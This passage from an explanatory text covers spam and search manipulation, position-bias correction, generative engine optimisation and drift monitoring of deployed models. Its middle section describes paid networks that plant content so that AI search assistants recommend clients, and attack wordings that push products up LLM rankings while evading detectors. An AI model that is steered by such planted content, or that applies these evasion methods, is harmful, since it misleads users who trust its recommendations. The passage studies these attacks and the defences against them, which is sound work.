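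Sender reputations also have to be kept up to date. *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set* (2012) compared four ways of scoring senders and found that all four became less accurate as the lists of good and bad addresses were updated less often. Between updates, a new spammer can send large amounts of mail before appearing on any list.

Salman and colleagues removed this kind of evidence on purpose by using a new SIM card. Mobile operators also check where messages come from and how many a sender transmits, and some apps use lists of reported numbers. Real users may therefore receive less spam than the study's figures suggest. However, RCS messages bypass the operators' older SMS network, so filtering them depends more on analyzing the text.

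Providers publish few details of their current defences. Gmail and Yahoo each claim to stop 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Hotoğlu and colleagues, but these figures come without the share of legitimate mail that is lost. Bursztein gave a fuller account in 2018, when Gmail combined sender reputation with a large linear classifier, a neural network and other methods that Google kept secret, so a spammer had to get past all of them at once.

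Gmail also tried to make its filter harder to study. Taylor and colleagues wrote that sorting the spam folder by score would help users find misplaced mail but would also help spammers, because they regularly test whether their messages get through. For the same reason, Bursztein advises providers to reveal as little as possible about each decision and to limit how many messages one account or internet address can send.

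Spammers have responded by acquiring better accounts and addresses. By 2007 they were opening thousands of accounts with reputable mail services, and were paying people to solve the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out, or tricking them into it. Bursztein reports that limits on each account and address later became a major reason for the growth of black markets in both.

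## Search ranking and AI-generated answers

Like mail providers, search engines can't rely on text alone, so they also use evidence that publishers don't directly control, such as links from other sites and user clicks. Each kind of evidence becomes less useful once publishers learn to produce it.

### Links and PageRank

PageRank, which Google's founders Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page published in 1998, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that are themselves well recommended. Imagine a reader who follows random links but jumps to a random page 15% of the time. A page's PageRank is proportional to how often this reader lands on it. If every page has at least one outgoing link, we can scale the scores so that the average page has a score of 1:

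PR(page) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ PR(q)/L(q), over every page q that links to it.

Here L(q) is the number of links on page q. For example, a web could have three pages: a newspaper, a good shop and a bad shop. The newspaper links only to the good shop, and both shops link to the newspaper. No page links to the bad shop, so its score is 0.15. Solving the other two equations gives 1.46 for the newspaper and 1.39 for the good shop.

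The bad shop's owner now builds a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to link to something. Twenty empty pages link to the shop, and the shop links back to them instead of to the newspaper. If S is the shop's score, each farm page scores 0.15 + 0.85S/20 and passes 85% of that to the shop, so

S = 0.15 + 20 × 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.85S/20) = 2.70 + 0.7225S.

This gives S = 9.73, while the newspaper and the good shop now score 1 each. Two empty pages would have been enough to overtake them. On the real web, a farm of 1,000 pages would raise its target to 460 times the average score without any genuine recommendations, because every page automatically gets 0.15. Links stopped being good evidence of quality once people made them for search engines instead of readers, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

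One countermeasure is to give the starting score only to pages that people have checked. Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed one such method, TrustRank, in 2004. If the newspaper is the only trusted page, it receives the starting scores of all 23 pages, a total of 3.45. The newspaper then scores 12.4 and the good shop 10.6, while the bad shop and its farm score zero. An honest new shop that no trusted site had linked to yet would also score zero.

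The size of the farm no longer matters, but the spammer needs a link from a trusted site. Suppose the spammer pays the newspaper to link to the bad shop as well. The bad shop's score rises to 8.3, and the good shop's falls to 2.3. Both shops receive the same amount from the newspaper, but the farm keeps sending the bad shop's share back to it. Spammers therefore have a reason to buy links, break into reputable sites or take over old domains.

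### Clicks that look like relevance

Search engines also learn from what users click, but people click more on results near the top, whether or not those are the best ones. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, split the chance of a click into two factors:

P(click) = P(user examines the result) × P(user clicks, having examined it).

In their basic model, the first factor depends only on position and the second on relevance. Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Result A would satisfy 400 of them and result B would satisfy 600. But A is in first place and B is in fifth, where only one user in five looks.

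| Result | Position | Chance of examination | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 400 | 400 |
| B | 5 | 20% | 120 | 600 |

An engine trained on the raw clicks would keep A on top and keep collecting the same misleading data, much as a lender never learns about the applicants it rejects. The last column shows the clicks after correction by inverse propensity, the propensity being the chance that the user examined the result. Each click on B counts five times because only one in five of the people who would have clicked on it saw it. These are importance weights again, here used to correct for position bias.

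The same weights can compare whole rankings. Joachims and colleagues measure a ranking's loss by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate the total for a new ranking, they divide the new position of each clicked result by the chance that users examined it in the old ranking, then sum these values over all recorded clicks. Keeping the present order gives 400 × 1 + 600 × 5 = 3,400, while swapping A and B gives a lower total of 400 × 5 + 600 × 1 = 2,600. With raw clicks the totals would be 1,000 and 2,120, and the engine would wrongly keep the present order.

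As with other importance weights, the correction is unreliable for results that few or no people examine. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, ordinary training did better than the weighted method when clicks were few. With more clicks, the weighted method approached the performance of a ranker trained on complete human ratings, while ordinary training barely improved. Underestimating a small chance of examination can be harmful, though overestimating it is usually tolerable. An engine that put B's chance at 10% instead of 20% would count its 120 clicks as 1,200.

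An engine can estimate these chances by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one and measuring how many clicks the moved result loses. Joachims and colleagues did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. They then trained a ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks, and it did significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test. The method corrects only for position, so it can't distinguish an interested reader's click from one that somebody paid for.

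### An experiment on Google's results

Outsiders can't change Google's ranking, so Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a Chrome extension that rearranged search results in users' browsers. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each new search and applied it in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. Over five months, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google and the rest on Bing.

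Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24%, a loss of 44%, when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when the extension swapped it with the third. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down to third. To correct for position, a click in second place should therefore count about 1.8 times as much as one in first place, at least on average for these users.

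On average, the first result got the most clicks, whichever result it was. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable, since the clicks each ranking produced would seem to confirm that ranking. Relevance still mattered. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

The experiment was designed around a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping-comparison services down the results while displaying its own in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, a one-place demotion, combined with the box and advertisements, reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

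Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. The Commission had, however, reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment also measured only immediate responses to small changes, and users who saw poor results every day might stop trusting the top position. A Bing experiment in the Commission's case had to end after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

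### A year of product reviews

Publishers of product reviews can earn commissions through affiliate links, which record that a buyer came from their page. Since a higher search position brings more visitors, publishers may gain more from improving a review's ranking than from testing the product. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" from August 2022 to September 2023, using the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

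Affiliate links appeared on 29% of Startpage's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's. The figure was 18% for a simple research engine that matched words in a fixed collection of web pages, and only 2.35% of the pages in that collection had affiliate links. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. The correlations with rank were nearly perfect, but they were calculated from averages over thousands of pages, and these features could not predict an individual page's rank.

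Google's ranking updates reduced spam temporarily. Many spam sites disappeared immediately or within two weeks of an update, but affiliate pages slowly became more common again before the next one. New owners had probably bought or taken over some of the spam sites. Others began as apparently legitimate review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often, which suggests that a reputable name can help a low-quality review section rank well.

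The data don't show that Google was getting worse, which is the question in the study's title. Affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat over the year, and Bing reduced the number of affiliate links on its most heavily linked pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Vocabulary became more repetitive on all the engines, which may be a sign of declining quality. Bevendorff and colleagues did not ask users whether the results helped them, and a page with affiliate links can still contain a careful review. Product searches attract unusually strong commercial pressure, so the findings are weak evidence about searches for news, medical information or a particular website.

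### Paid placements in AI answers

AI assistants with web search retrieve pages, pass them to a language model and return a single answer that cites some of them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing web content so that it appears in these answers. It only works if the assistant retrieves the page, but no person has to read it.

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a commercial GEO network in China. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then looked at what else the accounts that posted them had published. They searched for the brands these accounts promoted, found more accounts and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed a sign of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing titles with other accounts, or posting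 about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The search found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili (a video site that also hosts articles), Baidu's Baijiahao and 360kuai. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 apparent paid placements. They had ordered two of the articles themselves, and used titles, account histories and automatic classification to infer that the rest were paid for. A human reviewer agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles. The rule for identifying accounts was less discriminating than its 92% precision suggests, because it rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts in the test sample. The search probably also missed many of the network's accounts.

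Most of the identified smaller clients sold ordinary things such as bicycles, health products and financial services. The accounts often looked like news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili had nine followers. Ranked lists and buying guides grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements. Many described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers about road bikes.

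To measure the network's reach, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network targets. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. They attributed these pages to the network at three levels:

- **Strict (4.5% of pages):** a known network account wrote the page. This level misses copies on other sites.
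- **Extended (7.2%):** this adds pages with a title that closely matches a network article for the same client, or with a network account in the byline.
- **Broad (20%):** this adds any page that names the client, including genuine news and reviews.

Removing genuine news outlets and false matches lowered the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%. All of these shares apply to questions the network was trying to influence, so they would probably be much lower for AI answers in general.

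In a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked one question about each client's category. They compared how often the answers named the client with how often they named a leading brand outside the network. Metaso gave too few answers to include.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Client named | Leader named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
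| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin's high share came mainly from Baijiahao, which belongs to the same company. Most other assistants reached the network through copies of its articles on other sites. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces, using older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the current apps may behave differently.

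### Why the naming rates do not prove causation

Across the eight assistants, 52% of the 334 answers named the client and 68% named the category leader. With only 14 questions, the 16-point gap is not statistically significant. The gap also doesn't measure the campaigns' effect, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the campaigns. The campaigns would have added 2 percentage points if that baseline were 50%, and 47 if it were 5%.

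In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it and 15% of the time when they didn't. Popularity could produce the same pattern, since a popular brand gets more genuine coverage and a language model may have already learned its name. Publishing more didn't seem to help. The number of placements was unrelated to how often answers named the client, both among the 14 clients and in a separate test of 40 others. At least 79% of answers named the client in five categories and at most 17% did in four, a difference Tang and colleagues could not explain.

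In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast provided more direct evidence by showing a GEO service get major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The placements probably caused the recommendations, since a fictitious product has no genuine reviews or reputation, but one demonstration can't show how often such campaigns succeed. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a systematic test that inserts manipulated pages into saved search results and compares the answers with those from the original results, using 44 queries about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

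The assistants didn't repeat everything the network published. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, although some also cited network articles defending the firm. Google AI Overviews attributed the bicycle brand's title of "king" to commercial promotion. But when the researchers asked for recommendations of GEO vendors, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network.

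### How the network responded to exposure

The March broadcast used ranked lists as its main example, and the network moved away from them. Ranking titles fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

The bicycle campaign changed later and more abruptly. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were still rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 took other forms. Many were framed as corrections to misleading rankings or AI answers, then gave the client's "real" standing. Most of the accounts behind the new articles had already been promoting the brand. A regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing appeared at about the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the switch.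 Clients may instead have started asking for different articles.

A filter that had learned to recognise the rankings would have missed most of the new articles. The signs of coordination are probably harder to remove, because they come from how the network operates. When two accounts on different platforms regularly shared titles, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first.

### Defences and their limits

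It is hard to say which pages a defence should remove. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that language models tend to favour text that closely matches the user's query, so a page claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may be recommended even if the claim is false. Honest publishers are also commonly advised to match the words people search for, so a close match doesn't show that a page is manipulative.

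Detectors that read the text miss a lot of effective manipulation. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of changing a product description so that a language model ranks the product higher. The strongest attack repeatedly tested new wording against the ranking system, and moved 24% of products to first place. The researchers then asked another language model to judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. This detector caught 60% of the strongest attack's texts, but only 22% when a different model wrote them, and only 10% of descriptions rewritten in an authoritative tone.

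A filter for unnatural text caught only attacks that added garbled strings, because the other methods produced fluent prose. Adding a keyword filter to the judge helped, but the two together flagged about 10% of honest descriptions. Nimase and colleagues did not let attackers adapt to the judge, so a real seller who could test texts against it might evade it more often.

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked instead for persuasive techniques, such as disparaging named rivals or leading the reader step by step to a verdict. Their system detected 90% of one type of attack and 96% of another, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 listings were manipulated, the system would catch about 93 of them and also flag about 119 honest listings.

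On web passages, the system performed much worse than on Amazon listings, detecting 50% of one type of attack and 77% of the other. It flagged only one of 120 texts that listed every imaginable use for a product, although such lists improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches. Sellers could switch to this kind of text once a platform started penalising persuasion. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the system.

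Another approach changes how the assistant selects and uses its sources. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a ranking model to prefer original pages over versions rewritten for AI visibility. They also gave the answering model a set of written lessons from earlier successes and failures. Across five recent models, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. A fixed warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0%, and a filter for unnatural text had almost no effect. The assistants still used honest sources about as much as before, and the defence also worked against four rewriting methods it had not been trained on.

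Each test by Li and colleagues had one rewritten page among ten, so the assistant always had nine unaltered pages to use instead. This setup does not represent a coordinated campaign well. In Wenxin's answers about road bikes, 51 of the 98 references had the promoted brand or its hierarchy in their titles. An assistant that checks whether sources agree could mistake dozens of copies of one advertisement for independent confirmation.

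Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants count pages from a coordinated group as a single source and consider the account's history as well as the site's reputation. They also advise platforms to look for accounts that promote unrelated clients, copy titles or post about the same client on the same day. They used these signs to find the network but did not test whether acting on them would improve AI answers. Vendors could respond by spacing out their posts and rewording every copy.

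## Detecting failure after deployment

An organisation is rarely told that its data has changed, so it has to keep checking whether its model still works. A drift detector raises an alarm when incoming data or model performance departs from a reference. The most direct check is to compare predictions with actual outcomes, but these may not be known for months.

### Labels that arrive late

A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer reads a statement and disputes the charge. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that fraud may be discovered through an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback, and that a loan default may become known only months after the lending decision.

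The labels that arrive first can also mislead. If a lender labels loans by whether the borrower defaults within three years, it may record a default in the fourth month but can't confirm a good loan until the three years are over. So a year after the lender starts using a new model, almost every loan made with it that has a final label is a default, however good the model is. The lender could instead compare loans at the same age, for example by counting missed payments in the first six months, but this works only if early missed payments still predict default as well as they used to.

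Many teams monitor the model's inputs while they wait to measure its performance. According to Leest and colleagues, practitioners rely on measures of changed inputs and faulty data even though these correlate only weakly with actual drops in performance.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single number such as income. It compares the shares of old and new applicants below each income level and takes the largest gap. Suppose 40% of 1,000 old applicants earned less than €30,000, compared with 52% of 1,000 new ones. The largest gap is then at least 12 percentage points, whereas chance alone produces a gap above 6 points in only 5% of such comparisons. With just 50 new applicants, the 5% threshold rises to about 20 points, so the same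 change could easily go undetected.

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A lender that tests fifty features every day at this level averages 2.5 false alarms a day. If the features are independent, it gets at least one on 92% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the features and tests each at 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% a day. The lender could still have a false alarm on about 18 days a year, and the correction makes real changes harder to detect. In the income example, it raises the limit from 6 points to about 9.

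Testing features one at a time also works poorly for comparing photographs, which have thousands of pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of condensing images before testing them, using two collections of small pictures and a range of simulated changes. The best method tested the class probabilities produced by a classifier trained on the original data, but it can miss changes that don't affect those probabilities. Other detectors track changes in the explanations of a model's predictions.

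The choice of detector also matters in practice. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three open-source tools on aerial photographs. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% on images like its training data to 84.4% on images from another collection. One statistical test detected the change in most batches of 16 images, while another needed much larger batches. The results varied with the classifier and the collection. Methods that judged each image separately were fast but weak, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

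Even a perfect detector of changed inputs could flag a change that does no harm. The lender's model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, so if the salaried share rises from 90% to 97%, the overall error rate falls from 7.5% to 5.75%. With a large enough sample, the detector would still flag this change. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then having a person label the new cases that look least like the old. If the model is right about those, the change is probably harmless.

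The second problem is that no comparison of application forms can reveal a concept shift, such as the rise in defaults among restaurant owners.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels is to use the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Suppose the lender's model assigns a probability of 95% to its answer for 600 of 1,000 new applications and 70% for the other 400. If those probabilities are right, about 570 of the first group and 280 of the second are correct, for an accuracy of 85%. The next month, the model assigns 95% for 300 applications and 70% for 700, and the estimate falls to 77.5%. Unlike a two-sample test, this estimate distinguishes a change towards harder cases from a change towards easier ones.

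The method assumes that the model is still calibrated on the new data. Leest and colleagues note that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the inputs have changed but their relation to the label has not. For the restaurant owners, that relation did change. A model trained when 5% of them defaulted still predicts repayment with 95% confidence after the default rate has risen to 20%, so its estimated accuracy stays at 95% while its real accuracy drops to 80%. Shortcut features can also make a model overconfident, as in the X-ray example.

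### An alarm that works like a bet

An organisation can get some labels quickly by paying for them. A bank could phone a random sample of customers each day and ask whether they made the previous day's payments. It would want to check the error rate as often as possible, but repeating an ordinary 5% test every day brings back the problem of false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that a monitor should ignore harmless changes and allow continuous checking without increasing false alarms.

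Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's expected loss exceeds an acceptable limit, ε. Let z be the loss on a case, between 0 and 1, and let λ be the size of the bet. After t cases the gambler's wealth is

Mₜ = [1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)].

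Each bet may depend on earlier cases but not on the next one. It must also stay below 1/ε so that wealth never becomes negative.

Suppose the bank accepts an error rate of 10% and always sets λ to 2. A wrong prediction multiplies wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and a right one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler's bet breaks even on average. With a lower error rate, it loses money on average.

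The bank raises the alarm if wealth ever reaches 20. Let a be the probability of a false alarm, meaning that wealth reaches 20 when the error rate never exceeds the limit. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, average final wealth is at least 20a. But the bets are fair or losing in this case, so they can't raise average wealth above its starting value of 1. Therefore 20a ≤ 1, and a is at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains as a gambler's small chance of winning a casino's entire capital. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

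The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one monitor over its whole time in use, however often the bank checks it. A bank with fifty monitors could keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% by raising an alarm only when a monitor's wealth reaches 1,000.

The time a real failure takes to set off the alarm depends on the size of the failure and the size of the bets. If the error rate rises to 30% at the start, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases. At an error rate of 20%, it takes about 110 cases with λ = 2 but only about 68 with λ = 1.1, because smaller bets suit a smaller advantage. Timans and colleagues therefore base each bet on the recent record. The gambler bets nothing while the average loss is below the limit, and bets more as the average rises above it.

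A long history of good performance can delay the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average loss since deployment. If a model errs on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and 30% of later ones, this average takes another 3,333 cases to reach 15%. Timans and colleagues test the current loss instead, and can set their bets using only the most recent cases. In their experiments, which included satellite images from later years than the training data, watching the running average caused too many false alarms. The betting method kept its guarantee on false alarms and was the fastest of the methods that did, though it was slower than the running average.

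Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process late labels in batches, but its alarm then comes late as well. Its guarantee applies only to cases that have labels, so it doesn't cover the applicants a lender rejects.

### Stretching a small number of labels

An organisation that cannot label every case may be able to check a few and use a second model to predict the labels for the rest. Label-free alarms, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), control false alarms only under assumptions about calibration. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues consider these assumptions difficult to validate and use a few true labels to avoid them.

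In its basic form, their estimate is

error = (apparent error on unlabelled cases) + (true error − apparent error on labelled cases).

Apparent error is the share of cases where the deployed model disagrees with the second model's guess. Suppose the two models disagree on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled payments. On 100 payments that investigators have checked, the models disagree 13 times, but the deployed model is wrong 18 times. The deployed model's estimated error rate is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%.

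The second term removes any consistent bias in the guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If 12 of the 13 disagreements are also real errors, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for an estimate from the 100 checked payments alone. Zhang and colleagues also weight the guesses according to how useful they have been so far.

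The alarm rule follows Podkopaev and Ramdas. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound on the model's original loss, and the incoming data gives a lower bound on its average loss since deployment. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level set in advance, whatever the quality of the second model. Most of the experiments set that level at 25%, which is much looser than the 5% in the betting example.

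Each step of the experiments supplied one labelled case and fifteen unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images until the average loss passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only labelled cases did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised it. In the second experiment, a language model began receiving questions too hard for it, and its loss passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530. The unlabelled data therefore shortened the delay by a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second. The alarm came earlier when the second model was stronger, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small open model.

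This gain is modest but useful, and it depends on the labelled cases being a random sample of current cases. If the bank uses fraud reports from three months ago, the correction will reflect the errors made then, and if it uses only payments that customers disputed, the correction will be biased. So someone still has to investigate randomly chosen payments soon after they happen.

### Replaying faults on old data

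When no current labels are available, a team can try to recreate the present situation using old cases with known outcomes. Leest and colleagues call this counterfactual model testing. Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. But a failed link between two databases could give the model the same numbers by filling in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

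The method needs labelled reference data, recent unlabelled data and records from the software that prepares the features, such as how many database lookups failed or how old a stored summary was. The team first reproduces the recorded faults in the reference data, for example by deleting the same share of ages. It then uses features that the faults did not affect to give the reference cases importance weights, so that they match the current population. It runs the model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, the team repeats the test with that fault left out.

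Leest and colleagues tested this by introducing faults into real datasets. The table shows how far the estimates of current accuracy were from the truth, in percentage points, when the faults caused missing data.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weights on the observed features | Faults and population reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
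| Loan default | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The full method was usually the most accurate, but for loan default, the assumption of no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

In a simulated twelve-week run on the music data, where labels took 37 days to arrive, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a lookup of user profiles was failing for a substantial share of subscribers, but fixing it would have gained little, and a changed list of payment codes was doing more damage. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. It was not designed to catch every such change, because its weights rely on the assumption that people with the same values for the unaffected features still behave as they used to.

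Unlike the betting method, counterfactual testing has no formal guarantee. The main experiments also assumed that the team had already identified every fault. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as the team identified fewer of them. Real faults may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones. I would use the method to decide what to repair first, and still pay for some labels on current data.

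### A threshold that fails while AUC stays high

Even with complete labels, an organisation can miss a failure by monitoring the wrong measure. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a malware classifier on three months of files from a public collection and tested it on each of the next eleven months. AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold, which was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, flagged 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February. At February's rate, a company that scans 100,000 harmless files a month would get 620 false alarms instead of 100.

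AUC barely changes because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless files. If 0.5% of harmless files get higher scores and nothing else changes, only 0.5% of the pairs change, so AUC can fall by at most 0.005. A threshold this strict depends entirely on the few harmless files with the highest scores.

AUC also did not reveal a growing problem with new kinds of malware. Malware from families absent from the training data rose from 1.3% of the month's malware in November 2019 to 18% in July 2020. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of this malware, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families.

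Canale recommends monitoring how many files the threshold flags as well as AUC. The company can count its alerts every day without needing labels. A rise in alerts could also mean that more malware is arriving, so someone has to check a sample of them before changing the threshold.

### Did the model cause the change?

An ordinary drift detector gives the same alarm whether a recession or the model itself has changed the data. To tell these causes apart, an organisation can deliberately vary the predictions and check whether the data changes in response. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) divide the range of a feature into regions and give every case in a region the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. After a fixed number of cases, they swap the predictions between regions. If cases of a given type become more common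 in whichever region has just received a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because the effects of a recession would not be expected to move with the swaps.

In simulations, the method detected strong feedback well and still worked when other changes happened at the same time. It often missed weak feedback when the swaps came too quickly or when most cases still got the ordinary model's predictions. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the significance level was set at 1%. The data was synthetic or had artificial feedback added, so the method's performance on naturally occurring feedback is unknown.

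Arbitrary predictions might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for loans or medical treatment. A lender could instead introduce its model at randomly chosen branches. Suppose defaults rise from 8% to 12% at those branches and from 8% to 11% at the others. The 3-point rise at the other branches is a reasonable estimate of the change due to outside causes. The remaining 1 point is then an estimate of the model's effect, though it may also reflect chance differences between branches.

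This comparison is worth making even when accuracy looks stable, because AUC can hold steady or rise while a model harms patients. Averages can also hide a group for whom the model has become much worse. If errors fall from 5% to 4% among 95% of applicants and rise from 10% to 29% among the rest, the overall rate stays at 5.25%. An organisation therefore has to monitor the outcomes it cares about, such as deaths or wrongful refusals, and report them for each group large enough to measure.

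Adversaries can also target the monitoring. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on drift detectors.

### Choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If a broken database link is filling in zeros, the team should repair the link. Retraining on the faulty data would teach the model that zero activity means very little, and its predictions would be wrong again once somebody fixed the link.

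Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities or threshold without changing how it ranks cases. It suits a model that still ranks cases well but gives the wrong probabilities or flags too many cases. The general practitioners whose patients rarely have the disease need only the prior correction. The malware company could raise its threshold, but its first estimate of the correct one would be rough, because only about ten of 10,000 recent harmless files would score above it.

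A change in the relation between features and label usually calls for retraining on new outcomes. In Canale's test, monthly retraining raised the share of malware detected in July 2020 from 96.2% to 99.5%. But it did not help every month. In January the retrained model flagged 0.34% of harmless files, almost as many as the old one. In February retraining cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.03% but also lowered detection from 98.6% to 95.9%. A team should therefore compare the two models on recent cases before replacing the old one.

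Retraining can make things worse if the model caused the change, as when a hospital's alarm prompts nurses to check on patients. The hospital needs to estimate patients' risk without those checks instead, or change what staff do with the predictions. Retraining against an adversary helps until the adversary adapts, so it works best alongside evidence that is hard to fake, such as the sender's reputation.

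While a team waits for new labels, it can restrict the model to cases where the team still has good evidence. The lender could keep automatic decisions for salaried applicants and send self-employed ones to loan officers, whose approvals would also supply some of the missing outcomes. This works only if the team can tell which cases are affected, which is difficult after a concept shift that no recorded feature reveals.

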